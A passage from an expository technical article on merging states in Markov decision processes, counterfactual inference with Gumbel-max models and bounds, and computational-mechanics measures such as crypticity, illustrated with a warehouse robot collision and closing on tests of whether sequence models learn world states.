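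The proof also covers optimal policies. Because the bracketed terms are equal for every action, the best action in one state of a block is the best in all of them. A planner can therefore solve the small model and apply each block's best action in all of its original states. However, states with the same optimal value need not be bisimilar. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which two states have the same optimal value but different best actions.

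Merging bisimilar states also preserves the probabilities of labelled events. If we fix a policy that treats merged states alike and replace the rewards with a count of arrivals at "collision", the same induction shows that bisimilar states have the same probability of a collision within n steps. The argument extends to whole sequences of labels. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) defines two states as trace equivalent if every sequence of actions produces the same probabilities of observation sequences from both. When only the labels are observed, bisimilar states are always trace equivalent, so no experiment that records only labels could distinguish a skidding robot from one with a worker in front of it.

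### Approximate merging

These guarantees require probabilities to match exactly, and estimates from data rarely do. If tests suggest that a skid ends in a collision with probability 0.98 and a worker stepping out with probability 0.97, partition refinement separates them. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between states:

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [c₁ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c₂ K(s, t, a)].

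Here c₁ and c₂ are weights that add up to at most 1. Turning the next-state probabilities of s into those of t requires moving probability between states, and K is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. Since d appears in its own definition, one computes it by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. In the example, turning one distribution into the other requires moving only 0.01 of probability from "collision" to "bay", so the two dangers are very close.

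One can then merge all states within a distance ε of a chosen state. If c₂ is at least γ, the optimal value of the merged state differs from that of any of its members by at most 2ε/(c₁(1 − γ)). This bound can be weak. With γ = 0.9 and c₁ = 0.1, it is 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05. Ferns and colleagues also derive a finer bound. On a small grid world, it was much tighter, and the actual errors were smaller still.

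Approximate merging also has no single natural answer. State s can be close enough to t to merge, and t close enough to u, while s and u are too far apart, so the result depends on which states are merged first. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the smallest model within a given error is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. They also gave an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two models are exactly equivalent.

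Approximate merging can harm an explanation just by making predictions less accurate. An exact merge predicts labels and rewards perfectly, so it is a cleaner test of how compression affects the assignment of blame.

### Harms that the model does not mention

Perfect predictions of labels and rewards are only as useful as the labels and rewards themselves. In an example from Ferns and colleagues, a process has four states and one action, and the first three states have a reward of 0. If the fourth state's reward is also 0, all four states merge into one. If it is even slightly above 0 and the transitions are unchanged, the fourth state stays separate, and any two of the others merge only if they have the same probability of leading to it.

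A harm can disappear in the same way. Suppose a worker in aisle 1 sometimes jumps clear of the robot and breaks an ankle, and the robot drives on to the bay. If we represent this as a state "near miss" that has a reward of 0, has no label, and leads to "bay" under every action, exactly like "clear", then partition refinement puts the two states in the same block. The merged model still predicts collisions perfectly and finds the policy with the fewest collisions. But it treats a run in which the worker broke an ankle as identical to one in which nothing happened, so it might recommend a route with more injuries.

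Adding the label "injury" would separate the two states in the first round, and labelling skids and workers would split "danger". Dean and Givan's algorithm makes this easy because it can start from any grouping of the states and find its coarsest valid refinement. But it is hard to know before an accident which distinctions will matter and therefore need labels. Labelling every distinction would avoid this problem, but then no states would merge.

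### How many pasts fit one merged log

Even when the labels cover every harm, a merged log may not show how the harm came about. If the robot's log reads "start, fast in aisle 1, danger, collision", two original paths fit it, one through "skid" and one through "worker 1". Each had a probability of 0.15, so the log is missing one bit of information. Speed was a but-for cause of the collision on the first path but not on the second. If the robot had been driving slowly, only the path through "worker 1" would fit, and the merge would have lost no information.

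The number of possible paths can grow very quickly with the length of the log. Geiger and Temmel give a three-state example that could describe a robot arm with two grippers. From "wait", the arm picks up a box with the left gripper, picks one up with the right gripper or keeps waiting, each with probability 1/3. After either pick, it always returns to "wait". If the two picks have the same labels and rewards, they are bisimilar and we can merge them into "pick".

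Four original paths fit the merged log "wait, pick, wait, pick, wait", because the arm could have used the grippers in the order left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. Each further pick doubles the number of possible paths. After 20 picks there are 1,048,576 equally likely paths, and the log lacks the 20 bits needed to identify which one the arm took.

The entropy rate of a process is the average number of bits per step needed to record it. For this arm it is about 0.95 before the merge and 0.55 after, so the merged log loses 0.40 bits per step.

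Now suppose the arm alternates between its two grippers. It needs two waiting states, one for each gripper that could be next, which we can also merge. The merged table is the same as before: "wait" leads to "pick" with probability 2/3 and back to itself with probability 1/3, and "pick" always leads to "wait". But only two paths fit any merged log, however long it is, because the first gripper determines all the others. The entropy rate is 0.55 before and after the merge. We can't tell from the merged table alone which of the two arms it describes or how much of the past we can recover.

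Geiger and Temmel prove that a merge lowers the entropy rate if and only if two different paths can leave the same state, pass through the same sequence of blocks and meet again in the same state. After the paths meet, no later event can show which one the system took. If such paths exist, a long-running process will take them repeatedly, and the number of paths that fit the log grows exponentially with the log's length. Otherwise, the number stays below a fixed limit.

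The test depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If every state can lead directly to every state, including itself, any merge loses information. A merge preserves the entropy rate if no state has more than one possible successor in any block, as with the alternating arm. Models with few possible transitions are therefore the best candidates for lossless merging. Geiger and Temmel report that a model of letter sequences could be merged without loss.

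The theorem assumes a chain that runs forever and can always return to any of its states, whereas the warehouse robot's run ends. But the run has the same shape, since the fast robot's two paths split at "start" and rejoin at "collision".

Whether the merged process has a memory does not determine whether merging loses information about the past. Both arms pass the lumpability test, but only one loses information. Geiger and Temmel's four-state example with a two-step memory fails the test, and merging also lowers its entropy rate from 1.480 to 0.733 bits per step. They give other examples in which the merged process has a memory but the entropy rate does not fall.

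A merge can also hide the order of events. In a four-state chain from Chakraborty's notes, state 1 often leads directly to state 2, but state 2 never leads directly back to state 1. If we merge states 1 and 2 into block A, and states 3 and 4 into block B, the grouping is strongly lumpable and every transition probability between or within blocks is 1/2. The merged log then looks like a series of fair coin tosses, which would be just as plausible in reverse, so an investigator can't use it to tell whether state 1 came before state 2.

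The entropy rate also doesn't fully measure what an investigator has lost, because it is an average over an endless log. If nobody recorded which gripper the alternating arm used first, one bit is permanently missing, but the average loss per step is zero. If the left gripper was faulty and the arm dropped a box on someone, that bit determines whether the faulty gripper was holding the box.

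## How an exact merge changes the answer to "what if"

Merging "skid", "worker 1" and "worker 2" into "danger" changes no prediction of a collision, because the three states are bisimilar, but it does change what an inquiry can conclude afterwards. Suppose the robot drove fast in aisle 1 and collided. Investigators want to know whether driving slowly would have prevented the collision, and whether taking aisle 2 would have. The merge undermines the answer about speed by removing information from the log, and the answer about the route by removing information from the model.

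### Would driving slowly have helped?

Assume that the investigators know exactly how the warehouse works. The answer then depends only on what the log contains.

| Entry in the log | Chance of a collision at low speed | Speed a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Skid | 0 | yes |
| Worker | 1 | no |
| Danger | 0.5 | unknown |

The 0.5 comes from the usual three steps. A skid and a worker each had a prior probability of 0.15, so given the entry "danger" each has a probability of 0.5. A slow robot would have avoided a skid but hit a worker, which gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

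The figure of 0.5 is correct as an average over many runs. In 1,000 fast runs we would expect about 150 collisions after a skid and 150 with a worker, and driving slowly would have prevented half of them. An insurer could set premiums on that basis. But 0.5 doesn't describe what would have happened in any single run. A robot whose speed was entirely to blame gets the same 0.5 as a robot whose speed made no difference. A court that asked whether speed more likely than not made the difference would clear both robots, since 0.5 is not more than half. If skids had been slightly more common than workers, the court would have blamed both.

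The investigators need a log that distinguishes a skid from a worker. A better causal model cannot help them, because they already know the noise distribution perfectly.

### Would taking aisle 2 have helped?

The two aisles are independent, so the true chance of a collision in aisle 2 is 0.3 whether the log entry is "skid", "worker" or "danger". Any other answer is an error introduced by the model.

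Now suppose the investigators have only a transition table. They must add an assumption about the noise, and the most popular one comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). The paper begins with a step that has four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. One way to simulate the step is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths, in order, and see where a random number falls. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so the same number would have fallen in the stretch for outcome 3.

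This is odd because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If we draw the stretch for outcome 4 before the one for outcome 3, the answer changes to outcome 4, and we can't tell from any data which order is right.

Oberst and Sontag exclude the odd answer with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the action in the log, and pᵢ′ its probability under the alternative. If i occurred, the outcome under the alternative cannot be j whenever

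pᵢ′/pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′/pⱼ.

So the outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the recorded outcome. In the example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every possible next state j its own noise value gⱼ, drawn independently from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the standard Gumbel, and picks

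the next state j with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ.

The noise values stay the same when the action changes, and only the probabilities differ. The model can reproduce any transition table. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the model to get a single answer where the table allows many. The responsibility scores calculated by Triantafyllou and colleagues also depend on it.

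An equivalent description makes the robot's case easy to calculate. Give each possible next state a clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at a rate equal to the state's probability. The first clock to ring determines the next state. (If g has the standard Gumbel distribution, e⁻ᵍ is exponential with rate 1, and the largest log P + g belongs to the smallest e⁻ᵍ/P.)

In the fast run, the clocks for "worker 1", "skid" and "clear" have rates 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Suppose "skid" rang first, at time T. The rates add up to 1, so T is exponentially distributed with rate 1, independent of which clock rang first. We also learn that the "clear" clock had not rung by time T, but nothing about the "worker 2" clock, which was not one of the three.

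In aisle 2, the "clear" clock again has rate 0.70, and it races against the "worker 2" clock with rate 0.30. There are two ways to collide:

- "Worker 2" rings before T. The probability of this is 0.30/(0.30 + 1) = 3/13, and "clear" cannot have rung earlier.
- Neither clock has rung by T, which has probability 10/13. Exponential clocks have no memory, so the race starts afresh and "worker 2" wins with probability 0.30.

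The total is 3/13 + (10/13 × 0.30) = 6/13, or about 0.46, instead of the true 0.3. The answer is too high because the table uses one state, "clear", for both aisles. A skid in aisle 1 implies that the "clear" clock was slow, and the model carries that delay over to aisle 2.

If the builder splits "clear" into one state for each aisle, driving fast and taking aisle 2 no longer share any possible next state. Kazemi and colleagues showed that Gumbel-max then returns the ordinary transition probability, which is 0.3 here. So the single "clear" state in the detailed table was already a merge. Bisimulation would undo the split, because both "clear" states lead to the loading bay.

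In the fully merged table, the rows for "fast" and "aisle 2" are identical. The same clocks run at the same rates, so the "danger" clock rings first again and Gumbel-max gives a collision with probability 1. An inquiry would conclude that the route made no difference, although taking aisle 2 would have had a 70% chance of preventing the crash.

| Model | Log | Collision if slow | Collision in aisle 2 |
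|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism | skid | 0 | 0.30 |
| True mechanism | worker | 1 | 0.30 |
| True mechanism | danger | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gumbel-max, detailed table | skid | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Gumbel-max, detailed table | worker | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Gumbel-max, merged table | danger | 0.50 | 1 |

The error persists when the two rows differ. If the worker in aisle 2 stepped out with probability 0.25, Gumbel-max on the merged table would give 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. However, the merged table gives the right answer about speed for a log that reads "danger". Driving fast and driving slowly share some noise because both involve the same worker, while the two aisles share none.

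No experiment would show that the answer about aisle 2 is false. On the merged table, Gumbel-max gives a chance of 0 that the robot would have collided in aisle 2 if the fast run ended safely, and a chance of 1 if it ended in danger. Fast runs end in danger 30% of the time, so the average over all of them is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the same risk that a trial in aisle 2 would show. On the detailed table, the answer after a safe run is 3/13, and the average over all fast runs is again 0.3. Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual answers of any causal model average out to the result of the intervention.

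People can still use a detailed log to notice that a model is too coarse. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag learned a model from the records of 1,000 patients after hiding each patient's glucose level and whether they had diabetes. They used the model to derive a new treatment policy, which scored better than the existing treatment on standard evaluation methods but was actually worse. They then used Gumbel-max to pick out the 10% of records in which the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One such patient's full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no variable for glucose. Unlike the robot's merge, this simplification also made the predictions wrong, but in both cases the record contained a distinction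 that the model lacked.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any model other than Gumbel-max satisfied stability for every table. Haugh and Singal (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that at least one does. In their example, an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, she dies of breast cancer, and a court asks how likely she would have been to survive with regular screening. They argue for calculating the lowest and highest answers that any acceptable model allows. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Gumbel-max becomes the only option if one also assumes that the outcome is the highest of several scores, each with its own independent noise. But one cannot confirm that assumption from the transition table either.

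Lally and colleagues derived such bounds for Markov decision processes. They treat each value of the noise as a list that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. The warehouse has seven states and three actions, so there are 7²¹ possible lists, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁷. The five-state merged version still has about 31 billion. Searching over all the ways to assign probabilities to these lists is infeasible for a larger system, but they proved that the search is unnecessary because the bounds depend on only two rows of the table: the row for the logged state and action, and the row for the alternative.

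Let p be the probability that the logged action had of producing the logged next state, and q(x) the ordinary probability of outcome x under the alternative. Without any assumptions about the noise, the counterfactual probability of x lies between

max(0, [q(x) − (1 − p)]/p) and min(1, q(x)/p).

A fraction p of all runs match the log, and outcome x would occur in a fraction q(x) of all runs. At the two extremes, either as many of the runs with x as possible match the log, or as few as possible do.

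These limits are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add stability and their other assumption, which they call counterfactual monotonicity: the logged outcome never becomes less likely than usual, and a possible outcome that did not occur never becomes more likely. Let o be the logged next state. When the two actions have at least one possible next state in common, the upper bounds become:

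| Outcome under the alternative | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| o itself | min(1, q(o)/p) |
| x, which stability excludes | 0 |
| another x that was possible under the logged action | q(x) |
| another x that was impossible under the logged action | min(q(x)/p, 1 − q(o)) |

The lower bound for any outcome that stability allows is the probability left when every other outcome is at its upper bound, or 0 if none is left. For o, the lower bound is also never less than q(o).

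Suppose the detailed log records "skid", so p = 0.15. In aisle 2, "clear" was possible under the logged action, so its upper bound is 0.7. That leaves at least 0.3 for "worker 2". The upper bound for "worker 2" is min(0.30/0.15, 1) = 1, so the chance of a collision is between 0.3 and 1.

On the merged table, the logged state is "danger" and p = 0.30. "Danger" and "clear" have the same probabilities in both rows, so both ratios are 1 and stability excludes "clear". The chance of a collision in aisle 2 is exactly 1.

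| Assumptions about the noise | Detailed table | Merged table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.3 to 1 | 1 |

Investigators who assume only stability learn nothing about aisle 2 from the detailed table, but if they use the merged table, the same assumption makes them certain of something false.

Lally and colleagues measured how much their assumptions matter in five simulated tasks. For each logged run, they also looked for the policy that would have done best. Their method chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across all the causal models within the bounds, while the usual method assumes Gumbel-max. The last two columns show each policy's average result under the least favourable of those models.

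| Task | Mean width of bounds, no assumptions | Mean width, both assumptions | Worst case, their policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fairly predictable | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, unpredictable | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

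Their policy was bound to win this comparison because it maximizes the quantity being measured. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis, where relying on one causal model could turn a good result into a slightly negative one. The closed formulas were 4 to 251 times as fast to compute as the Gumbel-max probabilities, which require repeated sampling.

The researchers conclude from the widths that their assumptions are not overly restrictive. That is reasonable as a claim about the average, but the average leaves out transitions with an upper bound of 0, including those that stability excludes. The effect can also be small on average but large in a particular case, such as the robot's, where stability narrows the interval from its full width to a single point.

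In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) later extended the bounds to tables whose probabilities are uncertain because they were estimated from data. In the predictable grid world, they estimated how well the best policy would have done in 100 logged runs. The policy's true average return is 333. With a table learned from 10,000 simulated runs, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million runs they averaged 241 and 389, and with the exact table 249 and 387. More data removed most of the uncertainty about the table, but even the exact table left a gap of 138 because it does not determine the noise.

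The extension also finds the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a chosen result on average, even under the least favourable model. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most of the hypothetical runs out of the fire, and changing two would have brought over 60% to the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. Lally and colleagues compare these minimal changes to actual causes, which also have no unnecessary parts, but the definition of an actual cause requires the exact noise.

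For the merged robot, uncertainty about the probabilities removes a false certainty from the bounds. If investigators know only that the chance of danger is between 0.28 and 0.32 for driving fast, and likewise for aisle 2, then aisle 2 might be slightly safer, in which case stability would not exclude "clear". The bounds therefore widen from exactly 1 to between 0.28 and 1, a range that includes the true answer. Gumbel-max is still badly wrong, because its answer is at least 0.28/0.32, or 0.875, for every table consistent with those limits.

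### Is the merge at fault, or the assumption?

A defender of the merge can attribute the error about aisle 2 to the assumption about the noise. The true noise has six values, because there are three possibilities in aisle 1 (a worker steps out, the robot would skid if driven fast, or neither) and two in aisle 2 (the worker steps out or does not). We can keep all six values and merge only the states. Driving fast then leads to "danger" if a worker steps out in aisle 1 or the robot would skid there, driving slowly does so only if a worker steps out in aisle 1, and taking aisle 2 does so only if the worker there steps out. After a fast run that ended in danger, this model correctly gives a 0.3 chance that taking aisle 2 would have ended in a collision.

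In the warehouse, the assumptions also fail before any merge. If the robot skidded in the fast run, it would certainly have had a clear path at low speed. But "clear" was possible in the fast run and did not occur, so monotonicity limits its probability at low speed to the usual 0.85. The bounds of Lally and colleagues then put the chance of a collision at low speed at exactly 0.15, when it is really 0. They say that users should drop an assumption that an expert considers wrong for the system, but without monotonicity the bounds are 0 and 1.

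Stability can also allow implausible answers. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment that raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the chance of a middling one from 0.3 to 0.2, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 0.2. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes a patient worse, stability allows that an untreated patient with a middling outcome would have had a bad one with treatment, because treatment makes the bad outcome more likely relative to the middling one.

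The defender is right that merging states need not change the answer about aisle 2, and that a poor assumption alone can cause errors. But keeping the original noise gives up much of the compression. All six noise values still lead to different results in the merged model, so none can be dropped. The noise now distinguishes a skid from a worker, as the states did before. If the log entry is "danger", the answer about driving slowly is still 0.5, because both kinds of noise fit that entry.

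The original noise must also come from a source other than partition refinement, which takes a transition table and returns a smaller one, neither of which contains the noise. The same merged table would fit a warehouse in which one event, such as a power cut, blocked both aisles at once. There, a robot that met danger in aisle 1 would also have met it in aisle 2, so the correct answer would be 1. Investigators who have only the merged table cannot tell which warehouse it describes.

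*A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (Haugh and Singal, 2024) discusses a similar choice. A casino secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one, and a court wants to know how much of its winnings came from cheating. If the casino used two physical dice, it is natural to treat their rolls as independent, so a high roll of the loaded die is no evidence of what the fair die would have shown. An online casino probably generates each roll from a single random number, whichever die it is simulating, so when the loaded die rolls high, the fair die would probably have rolled rather high too. The two casinos can have identical probabilities but owe different amounts for the same sequence of rolls, though over an endless sequence the average amount owed per roll is the same.

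Sometimes the merged table needs only one extra fact. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) adapts Gumbel-max to estimate what one expert would have said, given what another said. It divides the experts into groups and lets only members of the same group share noise. If we do the same for the robot, with one set of clocks for both speeds in aisle 1 and another for aisle 2, the merged table gives 0.5 for driving slowly and 0.3 for aisle 2. These are the best possible answers for a log that reads "danger". The builder could store this grouping next to the merged table using almost no extra space, but would have to do so during the merge, while someone still knows that the aisles are separate.

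The way actions are named can cause the same problem even when no states have been merged. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays a text adventure by picking numbered options. When it meets a bear, it picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to confront the animal. Gumbel-max, applied to the option numbers, makes option 2 more likely, so it predicts that an agent that has just been cautious would be brave. The paper's method instead infers the noise at the level of what the options mean, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and then translates the result back into an option. This made the hypothetical actions more consistent in meaning with the real ones on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

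They advise against categories that are too coarse or too fine, and leave the balance to expert judgment or to the method that finds the categories. For the robot, using the name "danger" in both aisles is safe for Gumbel-max only if the same chance event would have produced danger in both.

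## Models that keep only what predicts the future

Bisimulation starts from a list of states and merges some of them. Investigators often have no such list, only a record of what a system did. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, builds the states from the record. According to Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, two pasts x and x′ are equivalent if they lead to the same prediction:

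P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every possible future.

Each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. The process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine) consists of the causal states, the probability of each output from each state, and the state that each output leads to. It predicts the future as well as the complete past does, and no model that predicts equally well stores less information.

The word "causal" is misleading here. Finding causal states only requires comparing how often different futures follow different pasts, which is association in Pearl's sense. In a weather record, a past that ends with a falling barometer belongs to a different causal state from one that ends with a steady barometer because rain is more likely after a falling barometer, even though barometers don't cause rain.

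### What the future reveals about the present state

Suppose a conveyor belt either runs (1) or pauses (0) each minute. After a minute of running, it is equally likely to run or pause. After a pause, it always runs. This is the Golden Mean process, a standard example. It has two causal states, A if the belt has just run and B if it has just paused. The belt is in A two-thirds of the time.

The statistical complexity of a process is the average number of bits needed to specify its causal state. For the belt this is 0.918 bits. The excess entropy is the amount of information that the past gives about the future, which Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give as about 0.252 bits for the belt. The model therefore has to store 0.667 bits more than appear in the belt's later behaviour, and this difference is called the crypticity.

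*How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) gives an equivalent definition of crypticity as the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains when the whole future is known. We can check this for the belt. If the next symbol is 0, the belt must be in A, because it never pauses twice in a row. If the next symbol is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, the belt is equally likely to be in A or B. It moves to A in both cases, so later symbols can't reveal which state it was in. The remaining uncertainty is one bit two-thirds of the time, or 0.667 bits on average.

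Mahoney and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a longer version of the process. Once this belt pauses, it stays still for three minutes and then runs for at least two.

| State | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A |
| A | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | C |
| C | 0 | D |
| D | 1 | E |
| E | 1 | A |

States A and E both lead to A when the output is 1. Mahoney and colleagues write that such a merging "can never be undone". In an ε-machine, the present state and the next output together determine the next state, so two paths that have met in A will pass through the same states from then on, whatever the belt does.

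Suppose the belt in state A is equally likely to run or pause. It is then in A one-third of the time and in each other state one-sixth of the time. If the future starts with a 0, we can identify the present state by counting the zeros. If it starts with 1 and then 0, the belt is equally likely to be in A or E, so one bit of information about the present state is missing. If it starts with two 1s, the probabilities are 1/2 for D and 1/4 each for A and E, so 1.5 bits are missing. The last two cases have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, so the average over all futures is again 0.667 bits.

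A process with few states is not necessarily cryptic. In the Even process, the belt always runs for an even number of minutes between pauses. The process also has two causal states, which record whether the current run has lasted an even or odd number of minutes. Anyone who knows the future can count the minutes until the next pause and work out which state the belt is in.

| Process | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy | Crypticity |
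|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Mean, two states | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Golden Mean, five states | 2.252 | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| Even | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

Models with equal crypticity can lose the information at different speeds. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) divides crypticity into a transient part, which the ε-machine loses after one step, and a persistent part, which still affects its next state. All 0.667 bits are transient for the two-state belt, but half are persistent for the five-state belt, because a belt in D moves to E before it reaches A. If investigators already knew the future, a snapshot of the model's state taken one minute too late would tell them nothing more about the two-state belt, but it would recover half of the missing information about the five-state belt.

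### Why crypticity does not measure uncertainty about causes

Crypticity measures how much of the causal state future outputs leave hidden, but each causal state has already merged many pasts. Suppose the warehouse robot repeatedly drives fast down aisle 1, and its sensors record "skid", "worker" or "clear", followed by "collision" or "bay". Pasts ending in "skid" or "worker" have the same future, so they share one causal state, "danger". The crypticity is 0 because the next output always reveals whether the robot is in danger, in the clear or about to start a run. But the causal state omits whether the sensors recorded "skid" or "worker", the one bit that determines whether the speed was to blame.

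A process can also be highly cryptic even when its past is easy to establish. The two-state belt has a crypticity of 0.667 bits, but anyone with a log of its behaviour can identify every state, because the state depends only on whether the belt has just run or paused. Crypticity measures what is hidden from someone who knows the future but has lost the past. Accident investigators usually have at least part of the past. Even if they can identify every past event, they still need a causal model to determine which ones caused the accident.

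Ellison and colleagues instead define states for looking backwards, called retrodictive causal states, which group futures that imply the same probabilities for the past. They show that a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, is exactly as predictable backwards as forwards, but that predicting in each direction can require a different amount of memory.

Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, give an example. A process outputs a random bit. If the bit is 1, it outputs another 1, and if the bit is 0, it outputs a second random bit and then a 1. With fair bits, predicting the future takes three states and 1.52 bits of memory, while reconstructing the past takes four states and 1.85 bits. A model that does both needs 2.12 bits. (The article uses "crypticity" for the sum of the uncertainties in both directions, which is 0.88 bits here. The forward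 part, which later work calls crypticity, is 0.28.)

So the smallest model for predicting the future is not necessarily the smallest for reconstructing the past. But retrodictive states would not help with the robot's collision. They depend only on what happens afterward, which is the same whether the robot skidded or a worker stepped out, so distinguishing the two requires a log entry made at the time.

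### When the system responds to actions

An ε-machine describes a process that runs by itself. For systems that respond to inputs, Barnett and Crutchfield define the ε-transducer, which suits an environment model if we treat the agent's actions as inputs and its observations as outputs. Two pasts, each now a history of inputs and outputs, are equivalent if

P(future outputs | future inputs, past) is the same for both, whatever the future inputs are.

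The last condition matters for a robot with an emergency brake that helps only after a skid. The ε-transducer, like ordinary bisimulation, assigns a skid and a worker to different states. An ε-machine built from the logs of a robot that never brakes merges those states, as on-policy bisimulation does. Because those logs contain no braking, the modeller needs experiments or other evidence to build the ε-transducer.

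How much information an ε-transducer stores depends on its inputs. Suppose a gate opens in a given minute only if nobody presses a stop button in that minute or the one before. Barnett and Crutchfield call this system the feedforward NOR channel. Its two causal states record whether anyone pressed the button in the most recent minute. If someone presses it every minute, the system is always in the same state and stores 0 bits. If there is a 50% chance of a press each minute, at random, it stores 1 bit.

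Suppose someone presses the button at 10:05 and the gate stays shut that minute. If nobody pressed it at 10:04, the press at 10:05 was a but-for cause. If somebody did, the gate would have stayed shut anyway. After 10:05, the ε-transducer is in the same state in both cases, because the earlier press no longer has any influence on the future. The state holds all the information about the past that helps predict the gate, but an investigator can't use it to tell whether the press at 10:05 made a difference. A log of button presses would let the investigator tell, because this gate has no background noise, so its rule and the log are enough to work out what would have happened without the press.

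### Do sequence models learn the states?

Engineers seldom calculate causal states. More often they train a neural network to predict the next item in a sequence, and the network may or may not learn the states that produced the sequence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in settings where they knew the true states and rules, so each permitted action led from one known state to another.

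Checking whether a network's next move is legal is a weak test. In one example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead, until a column fills up in one but not in the other.

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use whole continuations. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. It measures what share of these continuations the network finds, and what share of the differences in its output are real. The model that drops discs at random finds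 none of these continuations.

They also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The transformers predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The transformers' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

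A network can score perfectly on the compression test and still lack the information needed to assign blame. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes have the same legal continuations, so a network that keeps only what it needs to predict these loses the route. But the test examines only outputs, so a network could pass and still represent the route internally. A transformer also receives the whole sequence as input at every step. Anyone who has saved that input has a full log, unless the software replaced earlier parts with a summary, as some language-model agents do.

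### Boards that allow the same next moves

A later experiment tested which states networks tend to merge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. One was a transformer, and the other four (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) carry a fixed-size internal state from one move to the next. The networks' top predicted moves were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time.

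The researchers then gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked how each network labelled games it had not seen. If a network generalises from boards, it should give two games the same label whenever they lead to the same board. Across many sets of labels, the labels it gives to games with different boards should be independent. All the test games were reorderings of the same opening moves, so a network could not succeed using only the set of moves played.

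The researchers scaled both scores so that 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative one and 1 is perfect. The networks scored between 0.56 and 0.70 for treating the same board alike, and between 0.61 and 0.80 for distinguishing different boards. The researchers then split the second score by whether the two boards allowed the same next moves.

| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
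|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

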